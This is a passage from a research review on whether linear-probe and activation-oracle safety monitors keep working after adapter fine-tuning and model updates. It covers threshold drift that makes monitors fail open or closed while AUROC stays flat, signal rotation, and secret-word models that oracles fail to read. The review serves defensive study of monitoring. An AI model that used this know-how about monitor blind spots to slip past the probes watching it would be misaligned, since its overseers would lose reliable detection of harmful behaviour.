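Bakker and Louizos's results still conflict with Duan's in one case that is hard to dismiss. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B at the same layers and token position, with rank-16 adapters trained partly to refuse unsafe requests. Bakker and Louizos took their monitoring prompts from XSTest, the dataset behind Duan's refusal-compliance probe. That probe was Duan's most stable monitor, with big drops in only 7.9% of cells across all updates, yet Bakker and Louizos found average losses of 5 to 8 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Their test sets had only 135 prompts, about 60 of them unsafe, so a single unsafe prompt that falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by about 0.017. They averaged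 over nine runs per setting, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

### What "reliably" can mean

Across all of Duan's LoRA, merged and QLoRA cells, 752 of 1,680 (44.8%) had a big drop. Even so, 86% kept an AUROC of at least 0.70, while about one in seven became unusable with no change to the probe. These results don't support the claim that adapter tuning reliably destroys linear probes, or the claim that probes reliably survive it.

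The 0.70 limit is also lenient. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a frozen probe on a model whose safety training had been weakened by an adapter trained on a few examples. The probe's AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, depending on the layer and the training run, so it would easily pass Duan's test. But a classifier that used only the words of the prompts reached 0.813, so at the bottom of the probe's range, reading the model's activations gave almost no advantage over reading the text.

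A developer can rely on a probe only if it keeps its ranking of the cases, at the layer where it operates, after tuning with an adapter that nobody has tested it with. The available rates don't support assuming that it will. They also don't give the chance that a particular deployed probe will fail, because Duan's grid weights every monitor and layer equally, and the failures cluster in some of them.

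## Does the alarm threshold still hold?

After an update, a frozen probe can rank prompts as well as before and still raise far too many alarms or far too few. Shire and Kim found this in 11 of the 18 cases they tested, although the AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every case. Most of the updates they tested were not adapters, but an adapter can cause the same failure.

### Why the alarm rate can change when the AUROC does not

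In the earlier nine-prompt example, raising every score by the same amount changed the alarm rate but not the AUROC. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) makes a similar point about classifiers in general. Two sets of scores can have identical AUROCs and very different distributions, and a developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the new scores.

Suppose a probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.826 standard deviations above the new harmless mean, and 3.4% of harmless prompts set off the alarm. If the update raises every score by 1, the false-positive rate is 9.2%.

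For normal scores the AUROC has a simple formula, which *When Less is More* (2026) uses for detectors of AI-written text:

AUROC = Φ[(harmful mean − harmless mean) / √(harmful variance + harmless variance)]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Raising both means by the same amount doesn't change their difference, so the AUROC stays the same. The table applies the formula to the example, with the threshold fixed at 2.326.

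| Effect of the update | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Harmless scores spread out by 20% | 2.6% | 75% | 0.973 |

In the last row the harmless mean stays at 0, but the standard deviation is larger, so the threshold is now only 1.94 standard deviations above the mean. The AUROC falls by about 0.01, far less than the 0.05 that Duan counts as a big drop.

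AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a strict threshold even when the ranking changes. It is an average over all harmless prompts, so any 1% of them can contribute at most 0.01 to it. If 1% of harmless prompts moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 2%, but AUROC would fall by no more than 0.01. If nearly 5% moved this way, the false-positive rate would rise to almost 6%, and the loss in AUROC would still not count as a big drop.

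In Duan's results, changes in AUROC were only loosely connected to changes in the detection rate, which is the share of positive cases a probe detects at a 1% false-positive rate. Across all the updates, the high-stakes monitor's median loss was only 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points in detection. The privacy monitor lost much more AUROC (0.089) but less detection (6.7 points). These detection figures assume a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the updated model, so they don't measure how the old threshold would have performed.

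### A shifted score and a weakened signal need different repairs

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, used artificial scores with known properties to compare two ways a probe can go wrong: a shift in all the scores, and a weakening of the signal relative to the noise.

A large shift left the AUROC unchanged at 0.8037, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%, not much better than guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney weakened the signal instead, the AUROC fell by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss. So a monitor can fail in a way that is easy to fix without any change in AUROC, but a drop in AUROC may mean that a new threshold won't fix the failure. The scores were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how often either failure happens in real models.

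### How Shire and Kim tested real updates

Shire and Kim took 16 pairs of public model checkpoints, each a model and its successor. For each pair, they fitted a probe for harmful prompts on the older model, chose a threshold, and applied both unchanged to the newer one. They also tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cells.

The first phase had seven model pairs. Six went from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, to the version its developer trained to follow instructions. The seventh went from the Llama-3-8B base model to the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The second phase had nine pairs, mostly successive releases or training stages of instruction-following models. The prompts came from two public safety datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

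To set the threshold, Shire and Kim scored a calibration set of harmless prompts on the older model and allowed at most 1% of them to trigger the alarm. With 1,000 calibration prompts, as in the first phase, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. They therefore split the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times, set a new threshold each time, and averaged the results. They also trained five versions of each probe on different samples.

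Their main measure is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it, with the same test prompts and threshold. If the ratio is 2 or more, they say the monitor "fails closed", because it blocks or flags harmless prompts it used to pass. If the ratio is 0.5 or less, it "fails open" and has become more permissive than its developer intended. They chose these cutoffs after seeing the first scores, so the counts below describe the data rather than test a prediction.

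A control experiment compared identical Mistral-7B weights on two kinds of GPU. The ratio stayed within 0.3% of 1 at every layer, so a hardware change is unlikely to explain the large ratios.

### Why released updates are relevant to adapters

These updates are new model releases, and most are not low-rank adapters trained on a fixed base. They can change every weight, and some also changed the model's settings or input format, so they cannot show how often an ordinary adapter would invalidate a threshold.

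However, any kind of update changes a linear probe's score by w·E, where E is the change in the activation. The false-positive rate therefore depends only on how much w·E moves the scores of harmless prompts. Even a rank-1 adapter can raise all of these scores by the same amount, as in the three-dimensional example.

Shire and Kim deliberately produced such shifts with 30 rank-1 adapters, and the AUROC never changed by more than 0.01. They also trained adapters on three ordinary corpora without aiming for a shift, and the false-positive rate still moved, by amounts that depended strongly on the corpus.

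### What happened to the false-positive rate

In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells. In the second, three of nine cells crossed one of the two limits, two by failing closed and one by failing open. The table lists these 11 cells.

| Update | Test prompts | Ratio at 1% target | Ratio at 5% target | Detection at 1% target | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
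| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 5.2 | 40% → 79% | 0.9170 → 0.9112 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 3.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.9704 → 0.9665 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41% → 68% | 0.9199 → 0.9213 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42% → 57% | 0.9163 → 0.9161 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.9168 → 0.9211 |
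| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42% → 54% | 0.9163 → 0.9211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41% → 54% | 0.9170 → 0.9212 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 1.6 | 70% → 80% | 0.9691 → 0.9741 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned stage | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71% → 90% | 0.9730 → 0.9760 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77% → 84% | 0.9814 → 0.9808 |
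| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 0.11 | 74% → 37% | 0.9776 → 0.9733 |

The false-positive rate rose most in the first row, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by 0.0058. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the 1,000 divisions of the data, so it differs from 15.12/1.01.) At the new rate, a million harmless requests would produce about 151,000 false alarms.

In all ten cells that failed closed, the probe also detected more harmful prompts, as one would expect if harmful and harmless scores rose together. AUROC also rose in six of the ten. A developer who checked only AUROC after those six updates would have concluded that the probe had improved.

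The last row is more worrying for safety. The probe's detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. Anyone checking only for extra false alarms would have missed the problem. The rates are close to those in the normal example when every score falls by 1. But this is one cell, and the release also changed how the model handles word positions and long texts, so the result is weak evidence of how often updates make a monitor fail open.

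Four of the 11 cells are near the limit, and their ratios fell above or below 2 depending on how Shire and Kim divided the prompts. These are both Llama-3-8B base-to-instruct cells, the corresponding Llama-3.1-8B cell, and the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two Mistral base-to-instruct cells and the Gemma cell are far from the limit. The seven cells that stayed within the limits had ratios between 0.78 and 1.58.

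The failures extended beyond linear probes. When Shire and Kim repeated the first phase with a small neural network as the probe, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine cells, but the AUROC never changed by more than 0.008.

### An acceptable average can hide a change for some prompts

Shire and Kim also tested the 250 safe prompts in XSTest that resemble unsafe ones. Users who send prompts like these are the most likely to suffer from an overactive monitor. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, a probe at layer 16 flagged 48% of these prompts, up from 5.3%.

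The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts by only 17%, well within the two-fold limit, but more than doubled it on the XSTest prompts. Checking only the overall rate would have missed this increase, so a developer who cares about such prompts needs to test them separately.

### Would a looser threshold help?

At a 5% target, five of the 18 cells failed closed, compared with ten at 1%. The normal example suggests a reason. Raising every score by 1 multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by about nine but a 5% rate by only about five, because the lower threshold has fewer harmless prompts just below it relative to the number already above it. The absolute increase is still larger at the 5% target, where the rate rises from 5% to 26%, compared with a rise from 1% to 9% at the 1% target.

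Another of Shire and Kim's tests is also evidence against treating the looser 5% target as safer. They checked whether the frozen threshold missed its target by clearly more after the update than before, given the uncertainty in setting the threshold. Among the seven first-phase updates tested on Aegis, it did so for two at the 1% target and for six at the 5% target. Thresholds are more stable at 5%, but Shire and Kim found that this did not account for the difference, which they could not explain.

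### Why the two phases cannot be compared directly

It is tempting to conclude from the two phases that turning a base model into an instruction-following one upsets thresholds, while later updates mostly leave them alone. The design does not allow that conclusion, because several other things changed along with the kind of update:

- In the first phase, both models received the bare prompt, and the probe averaged the activations over all its tokens. In the second, instruction-following models received the prompt in their usual chat format, and the probe averaged only over the user's message.
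- The first phase relied mainly on Aegis prompts, while the second used only WildGuardMix.
- Shire and Kim chose the second set of pairs by a rule that they fixed before seeing any scores on the test prompts. They had no such rule for the first set.

In three of the second-phase pairs, the older and newer models also used different input formats. Both of that phase's fail-closed cells are among those three, so the format change may have caused some or all of the rise.

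The result also depends on which token the probe reads. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt, no cell failed closed and three failed open. For the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio fell from 2.25 to 0.495. Shire and Kim also selected new layers and probe settings for this test, so the token may not be the only cause. Still, a developer cannot assume that a given update will shift every probe's alarm rate in the same direction.

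Some independent evidence supports the idea that later updates are gentler. Shire and Kim report that *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper under review, tested thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. It found that updates to a post-trained model changed the false-positive rate less than updates to a base model did. That would suggest an adapter on an instruction-following model is a milder case than most of the first phase, but neither study isolates the reason.

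### The mean and spread of harmless scores explain most of the change

Shire and Kim propose that two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, account for most of the change in the false-positive rate. Let m₀ and s₀ be the mean and standard deviation before the update, and m₁ and s₁ the values after it. Their two-moment model replaces each old score with

modelled new score = m₁ + (old score − m₀) × s₁/s₀

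It then counts how many of the modelled scores reach the old threshold. The method moves and stretches the actual distribution of old scores, so those scores do not have to be normally distributed.

In the normal example, suppose the harmless mean rises by 0.5 and the spread also widens by 20%. An old score of 1.6 becomes 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.42, which is above the threshold of 2.326. Every harmless prompt with an old score above about 1.52 now triggers the alarm, so the false-positive rate is 6.4%. The shift alone gave 3.4% and the wider spread alone gave 2.6%, so the two together raise the rate by more than the sum of their separate increases.

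Both numbers follow from the change in activations. The mean rises by the average of w·E over harmless prompts. For the spread,

s₁² = s₀² + variance of w·E + 2 × covariance of w·E with the old score

An update that raises the highest scores most makes the covariance positive and widens the distribution. The distribution can narrow if the update raises the lowest scores most, because the covariance is then negative.

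Shire and Kim recorded their predictions about the model's accuracy before any second-phase test scores existed. They then tested the model on 63 cells (nine pairs at seven layer settings each). The modelled ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual ratio in 57 cells (90.5%), compared with 73% for a version that included only the shift in the mean.

The headline figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. In 41 of the 63 cells the false-positive rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so predicting no change would have been right in all 41. In the other 22, the full model was right in 17 (77.3%) and the shift-only version in nine. In the first phase, the rate changed by at least that factor in 120 cells, although Shire and Kim had no advance prediction for them. The full model was right in 103 of these and the shift-only version in 32. The change in spread is therefore an important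 part of the failure, and a pure shift like Varshney's is too simple a description of these updates.

The model also did worse when Shire and Kim shifted all the first-phase scores up or down by fixed amounts. Its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 in only 65.6% of those tests, and every miss came from a downward shift. Downward shifts leave very few false positives to count, so the false-positive rate is hard to both measure and model.

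The two-moment model explains a change in the false-positive rate but does not forecast it, because m₁ and s₁ come from running the same test prompts through the updated model. A developer who has done that could count the false positives directly. The model is useful indirectly, through a related check that estimates the new rate from the mean and spread of stored harmless prompts, without new labels. The same prompts can also be used to set a new threshold.

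An AUROC check misses most of these failures. In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in about 103 of the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. A check based on Duan's two limits flagged two of those 103. Stricter limits might not help much, because Shire and Kim found only a weak correlation (0.37) between the fall in AUROC and the change in the false-positive rate, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Similarity between the models' activations (CKA) was no better a predictor. The base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had a CKA of at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate still tripled.

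## Is the monitored signal erased, or has it moved?

In most settings researchers have tested, the signal has moved. A new probe trained on the updated model usually separates the cases about as well as the old probe did on the old model, so the information is still there. It is much less certain whether the same components still compute it.

### The refit test

Suppose the layer that a probe reads has only two coordinates. Before the update, harmful prompts have the activation (1, 0) and harmless prompts have (−1, 0). The probe reads the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0), and its AUROC is 1. The table shows three ways an adapter could make this probe useless.

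| Effect of the update | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC of old probe | AUROC of best new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal moves to the second coordinate | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Signal becomes nonlinear | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signal disappears | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The old probe does equally badly in all three rows, so we can't tell from its failure which of them has happened. Refitting a linear probe works only in the first row, which is the simplest form of drift. A linear refit fails in the second row, but the signal is still there, because multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. Only the last row is erasure, so a developer who suspects erasure would also have to try nonlinear probes and other layers.

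The result of a refit can be expressed as the share of the lost AUROC that it restores:

recovery = (refit AUROC − frozen AUROC) / (original AUROC − frozen AUROC)

The frozen and refit probes are both scored on the updated model. If the frozen probe's score falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after the update and the refit probe reaches 0.94, refitting recovers 0.09 of the 0.10 lost, or 90%.

Duan retrained probes in 42 cells and found a median recovery of 0.981, or about 98% of the loss. This is the main evidence for drift, though the benchmark has 2,520 cells. The median would be the same even if 20 of the 42 had recovered far less, so some of them could be cases of erasure. Duan's realignment repair also supports drift, because a fixed linear map applied to the updated activations cannot restore information that they no longer contain.

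Shire and Kim refitted probes across the layers of their models and took the median change in AUROC for each model update. Over 16 sweeps, six of them for LoRA adapters, the typical change was +0.0020, and four sweeps had a negative change. For identical weights on different hardware, the change was −0.00002. Ordinary updates therefore seem to leave the information in place. But the frozen probes in this study had hardly lost any ranking ability at the layers where they operated, so there was little for a refit to restore. The result is weaker evidence about the badly damaged cells in Duan's benchmark, where one would look for erasure.

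Some updates make the signal easier to read. The change was positive in all eight sweeps that went from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, with a median of +0.0059. Shire and Kim note that *The Base Case* also found later checkpoints more separable than the base model.

### How far can the signal move before a frozen probe loses it?

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured the movement directly. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model. Neither successor is an adapter, and distillation on this scale is a heavier intervention than most adapter training.

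Tsatsos fitted linear probes to XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts and tested each probe on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Tsatsos defined a model's safety direction as its mean activation on unsafe prompts minus its mean activation on safe ones, and measured movement as the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

| Base model | Successor | Base AUROC | Frozen probe on successor | Refit probe on successor | Rotation |
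|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
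| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The refit probes did better on all eight successors than the original probes did on the base models, so there is no sign that the signal was erased. The frozen probes did almost as well. Their largest loss in AUROC was 0.011, despite rotations of up to 35°. On a second set of prompts, mostly from the OR-Bench benchmark, their AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

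A 35° rotation reduces a frozen probe's performance less than the angle might suggest. Tsatsos calculates the expected loss by assuming that the two groups of activations form round clouds of equal spread. Under that assumption, a frozen probe aligned with the old safety direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation available in the new model, where θ is the angle of rotation. For the distilled Llama model, cos 35.1° is 0.82. The refit probe's AUROC was 0.930, so the normal-score formula predicts about 0.886 for the frozen probe, which actually scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles.

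The likely reason is that the angle includes movement that the probe doesn't register. Suppose the difference between the two group means is (2, 0) and the probe reads only the first coordinate. If an update changes the difference to (2, 1.2), the safety direction has turned by 31°, but the groups are still 2 apart in the first coordinate, so the frozen probe separates them as well as before. If the update instead turns the difference by 31° without lengthening it, the difference becomes about (1.71, 1.03), and the gap the probe reads shrinks by 14%. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because it rests on four values and the chat models did not show it consistently.

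Tsatsos also constructed 38 directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, so it seems to have rotated much of the representation rather than only the part that a safety probe uses.

Results from sparse autoencoders suggest the same. Tsatsos, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that feature dictionaries trained on base models reconstruct chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse than they should, and that the old features stay relevant but become active in different patterns. The results vary by model, however. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base dictionaries worked almost perfectly on the chat version of Mistral-7B but poorly on that of Gemma 2B.

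Duan's frozen probes often failed after lighter updates than these. The choice of monitor and layer may again explain much of the difference, since Tsatsos used the dataset behind Duan's most stable monitor and chose each probe's layer by how well the probe performed on the base model. Tsatsos's results show that a frozen probe can survive a large rotation, but they give no reason to expect that adapters will rarely break frozen probes.

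### Could the refit probe simply be reading the words?

A model's activations contain much information about the words in the prompt. If an adapter destroyed the computation that distinguishes a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous, a refit probe could still detect words common in harmful prompts. Its AUROC might return to nearly the old value even though the more useful signal was gone.

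Tsatsos's comparison with text-only classifiers indicates how large this problem can be. The best classifier, which used short character sequences, reached 0.728 on XSTest, while the probes on the base models reached 0.878 to 0.931. XSTest puts the same alarming words in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" is safe), so the probes were evidently using more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The probe's advantage was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a refit that only restored that probe's performance on OR-Bench would be poor evidence that the model still represents harm.

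At their default threshold, the base-model probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. After distillation, they flagged 38% to 68%. Part of the surviving signal therefore reflected whether a prompt sounds harmful.

The problem probably affects Duan's median recovery too, since Duan reports no text-only comparison for the refit probes. It matters most for the privacy monitor, whose positive examples contain concrete personal information. A phone number in the prompt is visible in the text, so some readout could recover it unless the model discarded that part of its input. Comparing the refit with a text-only classifier on the same held-out prompts would show how much of the recovery requires the model.

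### Do the same components still compute the signal?

Even if a refitted monitor clearly outperforms one that reads only the text, this shows only that the information is present. Researchers have to trace circuits before and after fine-tuning to find out whether the components behind it have changed. The results so far are mixed. According to Tsatsos's summary, Prakash and colleagues (2024) traced how a model tracks which object has which attribute, and found that the same components did the same job after fine-tuning, but more strongly.

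Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, suspected that this result depended on choosing tasks the model could already do. They instead took models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and trained LoRA adapters on five kinds of maths problem that the models initially did badly on. For example, a rank-16 adapter raised accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18% to 78%.

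Their method treats the model as a network. The nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another. To estimate how much an edge matters, they ran a normal problem and a corrupted version, such as one with the plus sign changed to a minus. Each edge then received a score:

edge score ≈ (corrupted activation − normal activation) · average gradient of the loss

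The gradient measures how sensitive the model's error is to a small change in that activation. Wang and colleagues averaged it over five steps between the two versions. The score therefore estimates how the error would change if the edge carried the corrupted value, without a separate experiment for each edge. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and checked that it reproduced more than 70% of the full model's performance on every task.

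They repeated this at successive training checkpoints. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, new nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers stayed much the same. Full fine-tuning also changed edges much more than nodes, so low rank does not explain the pattern.

The ratio of two or three partly results from how the method counts changes. If six of a head's ten edges in the circuit are replaced, most of its edges have changed but the node has not. The rate also sums changes between consecutive checkpoints, so an edge that drops out and later returns counts twice. Some of the edge changes may therefore reflect only small shifts around the 5% cutoff.

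Another result suggests that the edge changes are not all noise, since extra adapter capacity seems to help more in the layers where they are concentrated. Wang and colleagues trained new adapters with rank 32 in the five layers with the most edge changes and rank 8 elsewhere. On the same addition and subtraction task, these adapters reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.5% when the five higher-rank layers were chosen at random.

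A probe placed after rewired components receives a different mixture of their outputs, so it could fail even if the components are intact. Wang and colleagues did not fit probes, so they did not measure how often this happens. They also studied circuits for arithmetic, which may not behave like circuits for recognising harm.

Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, studied something closer to a monitor, a model that classifies PowerShell scripts (programs for automating Windows) as malicious or benign. The model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, came from continued pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on security texts, followed by instruction tuning. Such training usually changes all the weights, so the study applies to adapters only by analogy.

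Fetterman built 293 pairs of malicious and benign scripts that contain the same suspicious commands, then transferred the activations of selected components between the two scripts in each pair. Intervening on four attention heads in layer 12 reduced the average lead of the malicious verdict by about 81%, from 4.71 to 0.89, and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. The four heads evidently account for much of the decision, but in most pairs the rest of the model was enough to preserve the verdict.

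Fetterman also found this route in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concludes that the security model inherited it. The inference is slightly indirect, because both models descend from the Llama-3.1-8B base model and neither was trained from the other. Still, it is unlikely that two separate training runs built the same detector in the same heads.

The security model used the inherited route differently from Llama. Removing a suspicious command from a malicious script normally makes Llama less confident that the script is malicious, but removing some commands made the security model more confident. In the successful evasion that Fetterman traced most closely, the layer-12 heads still carried evidence of malice, but feed-forward computation before layer 13 reversed its effect on the verdict. A probe on the output of those heads might have detected the evidence even though the model classified the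 script as benign.

Post-training may also change the components that compute refusal, another mechanism that matters for safety. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a 2026 study by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem cited by Tsatsos, found that how a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct refusal mechanism. So even if one circuit survived, it would be unwise to assume that the others did.

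None of this tests a circuit that a model uses to monitor itself, such as one that detects its own errors or a concept that an experimenter has inserted into its activations. A direct test would identify the circuit by intervening in the base model, train an adapter, and then repeat the same interventions to check whether the same components still had the same effects. Comparing a frozen and a refit probe on the same model would show whether damage to the circuit and damage to the probe occur together. Among the adapter studies, the one by Wang and colleagues comes closest to this test, but it examines circuits for arithmetic.

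### When the readout fails and the signal remains

A monitor can also fail because whatever reads the activations changes. This is unlikely to matter for a frozen linear probe, but some newer monitors are themselves language models, such as activation oracles, which are trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) show in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that an oracle's own adapter can give it a blind spot.

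They first trained copies of Qwen3-8B with rank-32 LoRA adapters to play a guessing game. Each copy had one secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and learned to use it without saying it. They then built oracles from the same base model with rank-64 adapters. The experimenters insert activations from layer 18 of the model under study into layer 18 of an oracle, which answers the question "What is the secret word in this text?"

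All the oracles had the same training data and procedure. They differed only in which model supplied the activations during training. One might expect an oracle trained on activations from a particular model to become especially good at reading that model. The opposite happened. These are the results for copies that had trained only on the game and would give helpful clues:

| Activations used to train the oracle | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
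|---|---|---|
| From the unmodified model | 94% | 99% |
| From a model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| From a model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The failure was specific to the word each oracle was trained on. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

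The first oracle, the only one that had not been updated, had the best results in the table. It had never seen activations from an adapted model during training, but it named the exact word 93% of the time when the adapted models were giving clues. It did less well on models trained to refuse all requests for the secret. In this case, a learned monitor still worked after the model it was monitoring was fine-tuned with adapters, and retraining the monitor on that model's activations made it worse.

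This is consistent with the results for refit probes. A refit uses labels that identify the cases to separate, while the oracle's general training data was not adapted to the secret word. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout the training activations and so did not help answer any particular question, though the experiments do not establish this.

Bersia and Gaintseva then looked for the missing word inside the oracles. They trained linear probes on activations from layer 33 to identify which of the five words the studied model was hiding. When the studied model was giving clues, the probes were right 93% to 94% of the time for every oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. They also converted the layer-33 activations into a ranking of possible next tokens. The median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the oracle trained on the unmodified model, 8,788 in the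 oracle trained on "leaf", and between 15 and 367 in the four oracles trained on other words.

To locate the cause, they removed the oracle's adapter from one range of layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the secret word most strongly and consistently, while removing it from earlier layers did not help. The adapter's changes in those middle layers were therefore suppressing the answer. Because this test was an intervention, it is better evidence about the cause than a probe could provide.

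The probe results inside the oracles are weaker than the 93% suggests. The probes were trained and tested on activations from the same ten fine-tuned models, each of which had one fixed word to hide, so a probe could succeed by recognising the model rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this problem for their probes on the studied models, and partly address it there by testing probes across models trained in different ways. The probes inside the oracles also used activations averaged over the oracle's written answer. If an oracle reliably answered "tree" when the word was "leaf", a probe could identify "leaf" from the wrong answer.

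The layer-removal experiment avoids both problems, but it shows only that enough information entered the oracle for it to name the word, and that the oracle's adapter interfered. It does not show that the information was still present at layer 33 with the full adapter in place. The experiments also cover only five words and one base model, so it is unknown how often adapters create such blind spots in other learned monitors.

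## Which conditions decide whether a monitor survives?

The best evidence concerns two conditions, which are the property the monitor detects and the data the adapter is trained on. Longer training does not reliably damage the monitor more. There seems to be no published test that varies rank, learning rate or the choice of adapted matrices and measures the effect on a frozen probe.

### The monitored property

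Duan put all four monitors through the same updates, but the share of cells with a big drop ranged from 7.9% to 57.1% depending on the monitor. Those rates include quantisation, which hardly hurt any probe, so they understate how often adapters cause big drops. The last two columns of the table exclude the quantisation cells, using Duan's totals. Three entries are ranges because Duan does not say how the 16 big drops from quantisation divide among those three monitors.

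| Monitor | Median AUROC before update | Median change, all updates | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, adapters only | Operational failures, adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 42.6% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 6.4% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 31% | 6.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

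The privacy monitor accounts for 179 of the 231 operational failures. Adapters made one in seven probes unusable overall, and about one in 24 when the privacy monitor is excluded.

Duan offers two conjectures to explain the privacy result. The first is that the privacy probe detects a narrow feature, the presence of concrete personal details in otherwise similar text. A model may encode such details along directions in which its activations vary little, and fine-tuning may displace those directions more easily than the broad ones that encode harmfulness. The benchmark did not measure this. The second is that two of the seven adapter conditions (the privacy adapter and its merged copy) retrain how the model handles personal information. This can't be the main cause, because in a smaller grid of 216 cells the privacy probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, regardless of what they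 were meant to teach.

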